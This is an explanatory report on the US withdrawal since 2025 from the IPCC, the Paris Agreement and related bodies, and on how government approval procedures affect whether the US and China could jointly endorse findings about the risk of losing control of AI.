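# The US withdrawal from international scientific assessments since 2025 and its effect on joint findings about AI risk

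## How governments come to endorse a scientific finding

A scientific assessment is a structured review of existing research that experts write to inform governments. The best-known ones come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body with 195 member states whose reports are used in international climate negotiations. Assessments of artificial intelligence are newer, and their format is less settled. Since January 2025 the United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change, ordered its withdrawal from the IPCC and voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI. How much these decisions matter depends on how governments come to endorse findings.

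Governments receive most expert reports without being asked to approve them, but the summary of a government-approved assessment takes effect only when the member governments agree to its wording. This process produces jointly endorsed findings, which are statements of fact or risk that two or more governments have formally accepted in the same words. The shared wording is important because if the United States and China each publish a paper on the dangers of AI, a negotiator can quote each paper only against the government that wrote it, and the two sides can keep arguing about whether the papers mean the same thing.

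The findings discussed here concern loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. The American and Chinese governments matter most for this risk because most of the world's known AI supercomputing power is in their countries. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China about 15% and the rest of the world 10%. American institutions also produced 59 notable AI models that year, compared with 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. Developers train the most capable models on machines like these, and a model that people cannot stop is more likely to come from one of them than from a university cluster. If every government except the American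 one accepted a finding about loss of control, the countries accepting it would have roughly a quarter of this computing power, whereas the United States and China together have about 90%.

These shares are rough because they come from a dataset of 500 machines from 2019 to 2025, which can't include machines that their owners keep secret (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*). The two governments also don't run most of the hardware. Private firms made 91% of the notable models of 2025, so a government's endorsement of a finding affects how the computers are used only if that government then acts to influence the firms.

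### The IPCC procedure, from outline to acceptance

The IPCC has worked out in more detail than any other body how to get governments to endorse scientific findings. Its procedures, as amended up to 2013, distinguish three levels of endorsement (IPCC, 2013). "Approval" means that governments have discussed and agreed to a text line by line. "Adoption" means that they have gone through it section by section. "Acceptance" means that they have done neither, but judge that the text gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of its subject. In an ordinary assessment report, only the summary for policymakers, the short text quoted in ministers' speeches and newspapers, gets line-by-line approval.

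An IPCC report starts with an outline. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected officers (its Bureau) nominate experts for a scoping meeting, which drafts a list of chapters and topics. Governments then decide in plenary whether to commission the report and, if so, its scope, timetable and budget. Kari De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on plenary sessions she observed between 2014 and 2022, notes that even at this stage there are political objections, with some delegations opposing the words "fossil fuel" in an outline.

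Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, but the officers of the relevant working group choose among them. (The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts and the mitigation of climate change.) The officers must aim for a range of scientific views and regions, with at least one author from a developing country on each team and normally two or more. Rich countries still supply most of the people who draft the summaries. Hughes, in *The Politics of Approval*, found that 14 countries supplied 60% of these drafters in the fifth and sixth assessment rounds, with the United States first at 14%.

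The authors then draft on their own, mainly from peer-reviewed literature. When experts disagree, the authors must present any dissenting view that has significant scientific support, along with the arguments for it. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts review the second draft for at least eight weeks, and each government sends a single integrated set of comments. Governments then send a final round of written comments on the summary before the approval session.

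The 2018 special report on global warming of 1.5°C received about 42,000 comments across all drafts, and governments sent more than 3,600 on the final draft of the summary alone, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018). Authors also learn from these comments which sentences will cause disputes, and De Pryck observes that this can lead them to censor themselves before the session begins.

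The approval session usually takes about a week. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, authors and chairs sit on a podium, and a screen shows each sentence with its tracked changes. When delegations can't agree on a sentence, the chair sends them to an informal huddle or a formal contact group to work out new wording.

When governments met in Incheon, South Korea, to approve the summary of the IPCC's 1.5°C report, Saudi Arabia asked for an introductory paragraph on gaps in the research. The European Union replied that such a general qualifier would be unusual in an IPCC report, and Saint Lucia pointed to the 6,000 studies surveyed for it. Jim Skea, then a working group co-chair and now the IPCC's chair, instead proposed a single sentence saying that each section of the summary identifies the knowledge gaps in its underlying chapters. Delegates accepted it with small amendments.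 They spent the week negotiating every line of the summary in much the same way.

Delegates' amendments to the summary have to match the underlying chapters, and the authors judge whether they do. The authors can also threaten to resign, as they did when governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis report. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalled that the threat made the delegates "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

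The working group accepts the full report without negotiating it line by line, since each group's report can run to more than a thousand pages. The cover must state that the group has "not approved in detail" the contents. Chapter authors remain responsible for the text, but after acceptance they may make only minor edits and changes needed for consistency with the approved summary. Finally, the whole Panel accepts the summary in plenary. It can note substantial disagreements but cannot change the text, because every government had the chance to take part in the working group's session.

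### Consensus, objection and absence

Governments take these decisions by consensus, which means a text passes if no government present formally objects. The IPCC's written rules, however, do not let a single government block a summary. Under Principle 10 of its governing principles, the IPCC (2013) must use "all best endeavours" to reach consensus on a report. If the delegates judge consensus impossible, those who disagree explain their views, and the IPCC records those views on request.

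In practice, a stubborn government can get a sentence changed or deleted. In De Pryck's flowchart of the negotiation, if governments still disagree about a sentence after the huddles and contact groups, the IPCC either notes the disagreement or drops the sentence, depending on how many delegations remain unsatisfied. Governments do not much like being named as dissenters in the summary, so they tend to ask for a line in the minutes instead. Sometimes everyone agrees to delete the difficult part, which authors hate. In 2014 governments fought over a graph of emissions by countries' income group and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, because both bore on the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Some authors suggested afterward that they had written a summary by policymakers rather than for them.

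A government that is absent has less power than one that attends and objects. De Pryck describes a text as closed when nobody in the room objects, so a government has to be present to object. The IPCC can also approve a text without every member there. Participants from a little over two-thirds of the member countries attended the Incheon session, which approved the summary. When the United States announced its exit in January 2026, the IPCC responded that participation is voluntary and that the Panel continues to decide by consensus among its member governments.

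An IPCC summary has social rather than legal force. A government that let a statement pass at the approval session will find it awkward to dispute that statement later, for instance in climate negotiations. A government that did not attend is free of this pressure because it took no part in approving the text.

A government can take part in approving a report, however, without endorsing its findings. The American delegation at Incheon did not block approval of the 1.5°C summary, but it put on record that its approval was not an endorsement of the findings. According to Third World Network, its reason was that governments had never negotiated the underlying report line by line. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, nearly all countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused. In a statement quoted in Dawn's *Climate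 talks pause as battle over key science report looms*, the State Department said it was willing to "note" the report but that welcoming it "would denote endorsement".

Approval has some value. Other governments could at least reply that the Americans had attended the session and had the chance to contest every line of the summary, which they cannot say to a government that did not attend.

### Two designs without government approval

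AI has no equivalent of the IPCC. It has two international assessments whose wording governments do not negotiate.

The General Assembly appointed the UN AI panel's 40 experts in February 2026, and they serve in a personal capacity. They publish their text without government approval and state in it that none of its contents represent any government's official position.

The International AI Safety Report reviews AI capabilities and risks. Its sole chair is the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, and experts nominated by governments and international organisations advise on it. The UK government (2024), which first published the report, described its aim as a shared and science-based understanding of the safety of advanced AI, but a government does not accept any of the report's contents by nominating an adviser.

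### Credibility, legitimacy and salience

Researchers who study environmental assessments usually judge them by three criteria. Credibility is whether the audience believes the science is sound. Legitimacy is whether the audience thinks the process was fair and considered its interests and circumstances. Salience is whether the assessment answers a question decision-makers have, early enough for them to use the answer.

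Credibility and legitimacy are in tension, as Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Governments see a body as legitimate when it responds to their priorities, but scientists earn credibility by working free of political influence, even when governments find the evidence uncomfortable. If governments are too involved, the science looks compromised, but they may ignore the result if they are shut out completely. The IPCC gains a great deal of legitimacy by having governments review its text line by line, though it occasionally loses a graph in the process. The UN AI panel has made the opposite trade-off, giving up some legitimacy to protect its content from government changes.

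Sir John Houghton, a former member of the IPCC's Bureau, insisted in 2007 that no wording in the summaries had ever changed for political or ideological reasons. The quarrel of 2014 makes that hard to believe. De Pryck gives a more plausible account, in which most government comments make the summary clearer and the politically motivated ones appear where a country's interests are at stake. This is not very reassuring for the credibility of a similar summary on AI. A sentence about whether anyone can control the most advanced systems directly affects the interests of the two countries that build them, so one should expect politically motivated comments on it.

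A slow assessment also risks losing its salience. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years. The UN panel cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, there would be about 10 to 18 doublings in six years, and a summary that spent those years in review would describe systems no longer in use. The UN panel reports every year, partly for this reason. To approve an AI assessment line by line, governments would need a far shorter text than the IPCC's or a far faster procedure, and probably both.

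### One sentence under three designs

One hypothetical finding is that "current methods cannot guarantee that people will keep control of more capable AI systems." This is close to what experts have already published. The UN panel wrote that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking. In the press release for that report, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026). This example assumes that China takes part and accepts the sentence throughout, and that only the behaviour of the United States varies.

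In a government-approved assessment on the IPCC model, each sentence is shown on a screen, and the chair moves on if no delegate objects. If the American delegates agree to a sentence and it passes this way, the two governments have jointly endorsed a finding. The United States could still issue a disclaimer like the one in 2018, but it would have allowed the wording to be approved.

If the Americans object, they have to argue from the underlying chapters. They might argue that no field of engineering offers guarantees, so the sentence gives a minister nothing to act on, and that research on today's systems cannot settle what will be true of future ones. Both arguments have some merit. The authors could respond by proposing "Current methods do not provide high confidence that people will keep control", which keeps most of the content. Or tired delegates could settle on "Further research would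 improve methods for controlling advanced AI", which everyone can endorse because it commits nobody to anything. If the delegates cannot agree on any wording, they either keep the original sentence and record the American dissent, or drop the sentence.

If the United States is absent, the remaining governments approve the sentence, quite possibly in its strong form. China will then have accepted wording that the United States has not.

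The US government's position does not affect the text of an independent panel's report, because the experts agree on the wording among themselves and publish it. Two of the UN panel's 40 members are American and two are Chinese, but none of the four speaks for a government. After publication, the US government can praise a finding, attack it or say nothing. Praising it in a formal resolution would be an endorsement, separate from the panel's report.

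An American nominee can read the draft of a chair's report and press for changes, and a sensible chair will take good objections seriously. This gives the United States some influence on the wording, but the nominee's comments are advice, not a government endorsement. If the United States nominates nobody, the chair can still publish the same finding, but one fewer informed critic will have reviewed it.

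The table shows what critics could later hold each government to.

| Design | United States agrees | United States objects | United States is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-approved assessment | Both governments: the sentence | If delegates soften it, both: the softer wording. If they record a dissent, China: the sentence; United States: its dissent. If they delete it, neither: anything | China: the sentence. United States: nothing |
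| Independent panel | Neither, unless a government endorses the text separately | Neither; the United States only to its own public statement | Neither |
| Chair's report with government nominees | Neither; at most, to having nominated an adviser | Neither; at most, to having nominated an adviser | China: at most, to having nominated an adviser. United States: nothing |

Governments are held to findings they have approved more by political embarrassment than by legal duty, although De Pryck notes that civil society groups have used approved IPCC summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits. American conduct changes what governments have accepted only when governments must approve the text. In that case, someone who mainly wants a strong statement should prefer an absent United States to an objecting one, because an absent delegation cannot weaken the wording. Someone who wants Washington and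 Beijing to accept the same words gains nothing from an American absence, and may do better with a US delegation that objects but stays and eventually signs a weaker text.

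## How the United States withdrew, step by step

The Trump administration left the Paris Agreement after giving a year's notice and left the IPCC by no longer taking part. It is still waiting out the notice period for leaving the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the older treaty under which the Paris Agreement was made. Each exit followed different rules, which also largely determine how easily a later government could rejoin.

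### The Paris order and the review

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he told the American ambassador to the UN to give immediate written notice that the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which each country sets its own plan for cutting emissions. He also revoked the government's plan for financing climate work abroad. He complained that such agreements do not reflect American values and steer taxpayers' money to countries that neither need nor deserve it.

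Under Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, a withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's records, receives the notice. Trump declared in the order that the United States would treat its exit as effective at once, but the Secretary-General followed the treaty. His notice, *United States of America: Withdrawal* (United Nations, 2025), dates the notification to 27 January 2025 and the exit to 27 January 2026. *We're out of the Paris Agreement—again!*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called this exit more decisive than Trump's first because it took effect immediately. American officials did act as if it had, but in the UN's records the United States remained a party for another year.

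On 4 February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14199, published as *Withdrawing the United States From and Ending Funding to Certain United Nations* (Federal Register, 2025). Most of it concerned the UN's human rights council, its agency for Palestinian refugees and its cultural agency, UNESCO. The order also gave the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, 180 days to review every intergovernmental organisation the United States belonged to and supported, and every treaty it had joined. Rubio had to report which of them were contrary to American interests and whether they could be reformed. The deadline for the review was early August 2025, and Trump announced the result five months later.

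The administration abandoned the IPCC before the review was complete. Sixteen days after the order, it was keeping American officials away from the Panel's session in Hangzhou, China, according to Axios' *U.S. to pull delegation from UN climate science meeting* (2025). E&E News, in *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*, dated the real American exit to that month because the administration also stopped funding the Panel and nominated no authors for its next reports.

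### The list of 66

Trump published the outcome of the review on 7 January 2026 in a memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026). It lists 66 bodies, 31 under UN organisations and 35 under non-UN organisations, ranging from the International Cotton Advisory Committee to the UN's agency for women. The list includes the IPCC; its biodiversity counterpart, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES); and the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which the Paris Agreement rests. None of the 66 works mainly on AI, and the United States objected to the UN's AI panel separately.

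Trump told every department to take immediate steps to leave these bodies. For the UN entities, he defined withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities to the extent permitted by law". *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, by former American climate negotiator Sue Biniaz and law professor Jean Galbraith in Just Security, finds this ambiguous because Trump did not precisely say the United States would formally leave the climate convention. A government can stop attending a treaty's meetings and funding it while remaining a party to it.

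The administration removed the doubt seven weeks later, when it gave notice on 27 February 2026 that the United States was withdrawing from the climate convention, according to the Secretary-General's second notice, *United States of America: Withdrawal* (United Nations, 2026). The convention also has a one-year notice period, so the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027. In December 2026 the United States is therefore still a party, although it has skipped the main meetings and did not file its compulsory emissions report in 2025.

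More exits may follow. Trump wrote in the memorandum that his review of Rubio's findings was continuing. In September 2026, the United States gave notice that it would leave a European anti-corruption body that only Russia and Belarus had left before. ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026) reported that the administration was considering further withdrawals.

### Leaving a body that has no treaty

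A state that joins a treaty organisation accepts the treaty's exit clause. For example, when the directorate of the Inter-American Institute for Global Change Research (IAI), which was also on Trump's list, received a copy of the memorandum, the IAI (2026) reminded its members that under Article XV of its founding agreement a party leaves by giving six months' written notice through diplomatic channels.

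The IPCC has no withdrawal clause because it has no treaty. The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization set it up in 1988, and any member country of the UN or the meteorological organisation may take part. In its reply to the memorandum, the IPCC said participation was open to all these countries "with or without a formal announcement". Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* explains that a government that wants no role in the IPCC stops attending plenaries, nominating authors and sending money. The United States had done none of these things for almost a year when Trump signed the memorandum.

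The memorandum therefore has almost no legal effect on American membership of the IPCC. Trump put the Panel on his list of non-UN organizations, to which his definition of withdrawal does not apply. He instructed American officials to stay away, but he or a successor can cancel that instruction. The United States is still eligible for membership because it remains in the UN. It could presumably send a delegation to a single approval session, fight over a summary it disliked, and then stay away again.

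A country can more clearly give up its membership in IPBES. Its chair, David Obura, said in January 2026 that he had received no formal notification of the withdrawal, according to Dialogue Earth's *Trump abandons international climate, biodiversity and energy bodies*. When member governments met in Manchester the following month, the European Union expressed regret at the American decision, and Latin American and Caribbean states said they hoped for a return, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 3 February 2026* (2026). The Council of the EU recorded that the United States officially withdrew on 6 February, during the meeting, leaving 152 members.

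| Agreement or body | What the United States did | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | Gave notice on 27 January 2025 | Out since 27 January 2026 |
| UN climate convention | Gave notice on 27 February 2026 | Still a party until 27 February 2027 |
| IPCC | Stayed away from February 2025; ordered withdrawal on 7 January 2026 | Absent, but still eligible to take part |
| IPBES | Ordered withdrawal on 7 January 2026 | Out since 6 February 2026 |

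### The administration's reasons and the replies

In *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), published the same day as the memorandum, the White House argued that many of the 66 bodies promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs" that conflict with American sovereignty and economic strength, and that taxpayers had spent billions on them with little return.

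Rubio (2026) was blunter in *Withdrawal from Wasteful, Ineffective, or Harmful International Organizations*, listing "climate orthodoxy" with diversity mandates as a symptom of a "globalist project" and accusing the organisations of actively seeking to constrain American sovereignty. He also said that the United States would no longer give "the legitimizing weight of our participation" to institutions that are irrelevant to its interests or conflict with them. This remark matters more for joint findings than the complaints about money. In 2018 American delegates could let an IPCC summary pass and then deny that they had endorsed it, but an official who believes that taking part already lends legitimacy has little use for that compromise.

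Critics of the withdrawals have the stronger argument on cost, because leaving these bodies saves little money. The Center for Global Development's *The US Is Staying in Most International Organizations, but Slashing Support* compares the withdrawals with the State Department's list of 160 international organisations that it funded in 2023. By January 2026 the United States had left 22 of them, which had received about $648 million, or 4% of the total. Without the World Health Organization and UNESCO, the share falls below 1%. The count omits UN offices funded from the UN's general budget, but leaving those offices does not reduce what the United States owes. The UN replied in its *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2026) that contributions to that budget are a legal obligation for every member state. The IPCC cost even less. Carbon Brief estimates that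 the United States has given it about $67 million since 1988, less than $2 million a year.

The administration saved a lot of money on international organisations, mostly by paying less to those the United States still belongs to. American funding commitments to the ten largest recipients other than NATO fell from about $11.1 billion in fiscal year 2023 to $4.3 billion in 2025, according to the Center for Global Development.

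The sovereignty argument is hard to apply to the climate bodies. The United States insisted that the convention's emissions aim for rich countries be non-binding, as Biniaz and Galbraith recall, and the Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target. Supporters of withdrawal have a stronger version of the argument, about who can commit the country. The Competitive Enterprise Institute objects that Presidents Obama and Biden joined the Paris Agreement without the Senate's consent. But the Senate approved the 1992 convention without opposition, and the IPCC asks governments to agree on what the research shows, which does not commit them to any policy.

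Critics mostly responded to the charge of ideology with indignation. Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, a former vice-chair of the IPCC, instead told Carbon Brief that an agreement between Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, neither known for progressive politics, had made it easier to create the panel. Obura answered that a government's departure does not change the science.

Other critics argued that the exits would hurt the United States. In UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026), Simon Stiell, head of the climate convention's secretariat, predicted damage to American jobs and living standards. In the World Resources Institute's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026), David Widawsky called the decision a strategic blunder that gives away American advantage for nothing. Both men work for organisations with a stake in the treaty, and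 neither statement includes an estimate of the loss.

Delta Merner of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Dialogue Earth that American scientists may still write for the IPCC, but their country can no longer help guide the assessments that other governments rely on. Some of Trump's opponents are relieved. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council told Carbon Brief that Trump's negotiators would only have "messed things up" at the UN climate talks.

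### Earlier exits left the assessment alone

American governments had rejected climate agreements before without leaving the IPCC. President Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for rich countries, but senators opposed it because it exempted China, India and other large developing countries. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, but American delegates kept attending IPCC meetings. According to Carbon Brief, the Hangzhou session of 2025 was the first plenary the United States had missed since the Panel was founded in 1988.

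Trump's first term followed the same pattern. His administration gave notice on the Paris Agreement in November 2019, as soon as the treaty's three-year lock-in allowed, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. It stayed in the climate convention, and Biniaz and Galbraith judge that it took a constructive part in the meetings. In 2017 it cut its contributions to the IPCC and other countries had to make up the difference, so Axios is slightly generous in recalling that Trump did not interfere with American work there. But American delegates still helped negotiate the 1.5°C summary at Incheon in 2018, after Trump had announced that he would leave the Paris Agreement.

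For more than three decades, other governments could expect the United States to help settle the wording of climate science even when it refused to act on the science. This helped them because negotiators who disagree about who should cut emissions can still bargain if they accept the same account of what emissions do. In his second term, Trump gave up both the shared account and the treaties. He gave up the account first, when his officials missed the Hangzhou session eleven months before the Paris exit took effect.

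### Routes back

Returning to the IPCC would be the simplest step. A president could cancel the instruction to agencies and send a delegation to the next plenary without a vote in Congress or a waiting period. But the delegation would have no say over wording that other governments had already approved. The IPCC plans to approve a special report on cities in March 2027 and to publish the synthesis of its current assessment by late 2029. A president who takes office in January 2029 and acts quickly could probably send delegates to the session that approves the synthesis, but not to the earlier sessions that approve other summaries.

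The Paris Agreement takes 30 days to rejoin. Biden started the process on his first day in office in 2021, and he needed nobody's consent because Obama had treated Paris as an executive agreement, which a president can join alone. Only parties to the climate convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, however. Until 27 February 2027 the United States meets that condition. After that date it would first have to rejoin the convention, which takes 90 days from the deposit of a new instrument of ratification or accession. A president elected in 2028 could have the country back in both treaties within 120 days of taking office, by the reckoning of Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*

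It is disputed whether the president could do this without the Senate, and the first question is whether Trump could leave without it. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty but sets no procedure for ending one. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), a case about President Carter's termination of a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court declined to decide the question. A lower court also declined in 2002, in a case about a missile treaty with Russia. Most legal scholars think a president may withdraw alone if the treaty's terms allow it and Congress has set no limits. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, disagrees. Under his "mirror image" rule, leaving a treaty would need the same kind of approval as joining it. No court has adopted the rule, and Nevitt and Patel think the exit is probably a fait accompli.

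Biniaz and Galbraith hold that the Senate's 1992 consent is still in force and that a future president can use it again to rejoin. Nevitt and Patel note that nothing in the resolution limits the consent to one unbroken period of membership. Oona Hathaway of Yale Law School pointed Carbon Brief to precedents in other bodies: the Ford administration took the United States out of the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and Carter brought it back in 1980 without going to Congress, while presidents have left and rejoined UNESCO repeatedly.

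Scientific American reported that other experts believe the Senate's original consent lapses once the country leaves. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher on climate negotiations, agrees and told Carbon Brief that there is "no way back now" into the climate treaties. If she is right, a president would need 67 votes in a full Senate to rejoin, which looks unattainable while the parties are so divided on climate. Michael Gerrard of Columbia Law School told Inside Climate News that the law is unsettled on both leaving and rejoining (*As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*).

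In practice, the view of Biniaz and Galbraith will probably prevail, because judges who would not stop a president from leaving a treaty are unlikely to stop another from rejoining it. But the next president could then leave again just as easily, so other governments may give less weight to an American signature even after a return.

### What the new Congress can do

The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will have about eight weeks before the exit from the climate convention takes effect. In theory it could forbid the withdrawal by law, as an earlier Congress did for NATO in 2023. Biniaz told Carbon Brief that this was politically unlikely. The law would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Even if the law passed, the administration might not obey it. In 2019 Congress required four months' notice before any withdrawal from the Open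 Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over one another's military sites. The Justice Department concluded that the waiting period interfered with the president's exclusive authority over treaties.

Congress has more control over money. In early 2026, according to the Center for Global Development, it looked set to provide $1.7 billion for the State Department's main accounts for international organisations, compared with the $0.3 billion the administration had requested. But Congress cannot deposit an instrument of ratification, and it does not choose the country's delegates to the IPCC. Eighteen members of the House went to the UN climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026 to press for renewed cooperation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) notes that the United States remained outside the Paris Agreement after the visit.

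Lawmakers could also make a later return harder or easier. A law cancelling the Senate's 1992 consent to the convention would close the quick route back, because a president would then need new approval. Senators who want to keep that route open could pass a resolution declaring that the consent still stands. The resolution would not bind a court, but the next president could cite it if opponents claimed that the consent had expired.

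## What US absence and objection did to climate and environmental assessments

The Trump administration stopped taking part in the IPCC in February 2025. In the almost two years since, the Panel has lost US delegates, money, staff, authors and data, some of which have been much easier to replace than others. American officials treated the UN's Global Environment Outlook differently, skipping its earlier meetings and then objecting to its summary.

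### Delegates

Governments met in Hangzhou from 24 February to 1 March 2025 to settle the outlines of the three main reports in the IPCC's seventh assessment. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) recorded 300 delegates from 124 member countries, none from the United States. The US administration also stopped Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist and a co-chair of the working group on mitigation (cutting emissions), from attending. Her fellow co-chair, Joy Jacqueline Pereira, opened and closed the group's session without her, and the group agreed on a 15-chapter outline after five days of argument. The United States also missed the next session, in Lima in October 2025.

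The IPCC is used to working without many of its member governments. The Hangzhou session overran by more than 30 hours, and most delegates from developing countries had left before the final decisions. Australia pointed out that it was the only South-West Pacific country still there. Only 106 countries sent representatives to Bangkok in March 2026. According to a negotiator from Chad quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), fewer than ten African countries managed to take part when the Panel met online that December. The other absent governments were short of staff, money or a reliable internet connection, but the United States chose to stay away.

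American officials used to review each IPCC summary for policymakers and help approve it, but governments have not had a summary to approve since March 2023. The summary of the special report on cities, due for approval in March 2027, will be the first the United States misses if it keeps its present policy. Until then, nobody can say how the absence of an American delegation changes a summary's wording.

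### Money

The United States gave the IPCC about $1.8 million in 2024, according to E&E News. Germany, the second-largest donor, gave $383,000. In 2025 the United States gave nothing. Carbon Brief calculates that the United States has supplied around 30% of all voluntary contributions since the IPCC began, more than four times as much as the European Union, the next-largest direct contributor.

In Bangkok the secretariat told governments that the Panel had spent more than it received in contributions in both 2024 and 2025 and that, at this rate, its cash would run out by the end of 2028 (Templeton and Wilkins, 2026, *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*). The secretariat outlined two levels of savings. The milder would move some meetings online, while the harsher would move all of them online and suspend several of the Panel's activities.

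Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) links the pressure on the budget to the American withdrawal, which explains only part of it. The fund was already running a deficit in 2024, when the United States was still its largest donor.

Other governments can afford to replace the American money, as they did after the US cut of 2017. South Korea announced in Bangkok that it would double its payment for 2026, but the European Union warned the secretariat not to assume that past donors would maintain their contributions. By contrast, Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists have promised to cover the US shortfall at the climate convention's secretariat, where the United States normally funds about 22% of the core budget.

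In the autumn of 2026 the IPCC came close to halting much of its work because governments had not approved a budget for 2027. The Chilean delegate Fabrice Lambert explained that without an approved budget, the secretariat may not spend even the money it has. Each proposed budget implied a timetable for the next reports, and governments could not agree on the timetable. The Panel would have faced the same deadline even if the United States had paid its usual $1.8 million.

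### Staff and authors

Each IPCC working group has a technical support unit, a small staff that helps the co-chairs with scientific and practical work. These units are usually based in the co-chairs' home countries. NASA supplied the American part of the mitigation group's unit under a contract, which it ended shortly before the Hangzhou session. It also abolished Calvin's post as chief scientist.

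This must have made the group's work harder, but the main milestones stayed on schedule. The mitigation group agreed on its outline in Hangzhou, and the IPCC selected authors for all three working groups in August 2025. They held their first joint meeting that December.

American scientists also joined IPCC reports without their government's support. The State Department traditionally nominated them and paid for their travel. When it declined to do either in 2025, a group of universities formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, which nominated 282 people. The IPCC accepted 63 American scientists, according to E&E News. Carbon Brief counts 55 authors across the three main reports, and its figure may differ because it counts people by whether their employer is American. The Alliance and several philanthropies have raised money for the authors' travel.

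However, federal scientists, many of them from NASA and the ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, no longer make up as large a part of the American contingent as they once did. Pamela McElwee of Rutgers University, who chairs the Alliance's steering committee, told E&E News that the number willing to be nominated had "dropped precipitously" because they felt they could no longer play that role. Universities could not protect government employees who feared for their jobs, even though they could replace the State Department as a nominating body.

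Americans can still hold senior positions in the IPCC as individuals. Ko Barrett, an American, was the Panel's interim secretary when governments met in Addis Ababa in October 2026, and she submitted the paper on timetable options that they spent the week discussing.

### Data

The United States is the world's second-largest annual emitter of greenhouse gases, so its failure to file an emissions report in 2025 left a large gap in the official figures. The IPCC often relies on estimates by independent researchers, which limits the damage, but William Lamb of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research told Carbon Brief that national inventories are still important.

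Robbie Andrew of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO thinks outsiders can "get pretty close" to the carbon dioxide figures the American government used to publish. They can fairly easily calculate emissions from energy using the amount of coal, oil and gas a country burns. Emissions from farming and land use, and of gases other than carbon dioxide, are much harder to estimate. Even the energy calculation depends on the US Energy Information Administration, a government agency, continuing to publish detailed statistics. Andrew expects energy companies would be very unhappy if it stopped, but he sees no guarantee that it will continue.

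### The dispute over the timetable

The IPCC's most serious problem since 2025 has been a dispute over when to finish its three working group reports. Some governments want all three finished in time for the second global stocktake, which ends at the UN climate conference in late 2028, and others want at least one of them later. The stocktake is a review that the parties to the Paris Agreement carry out every five years to assess their collective progress. According to SDG Knowledge Hub's *IPCC 63 reveals entrenched positions on AR7 workplan*, governments settled the timetables of the two previous assessments with little difficulty.

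In Hangzhou, more than 20 delegations, including Germany, Japan, Chad and Nepal, urged the Panel to adopt the schedule its officers had prepared. Jamaica spoke for small island states whose delegates had already left. India, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and South Africa wanted the schedule revised, and Kenya asked for more flexibility. Italy, Ireland and others offered to delay the mitigation report's approval session by a month. India had proposed April 2029 for that report, and India and South Africa replied that a month or two was not a counter-offer.

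Each camp blocked a draft decision in Bangkok. The first draft would have set up a task group, open to every member, to work on the timetable between sessions. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Kenya, Brazil, Belarus and China supported it, but Panama, Chile, Belgium, the Netherlands and several others rejected it. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, then removed the task group from the draft, and India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and more than a dozen other countries rejected the new version. Skea closed the item without a decision.

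In Addis Ababa, delegates produced seven options for the timing of the reports and reduced them to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four with their dates. All of them place the report on physical science in April or May 2028. The governments' dispute, which has lasted nearly three years, is about the reports on impacts and mitigation, which bear more directly on what each country should do. The proposed dates for the mitigation report range from September 2028 to July 2029, a difference of ten months.

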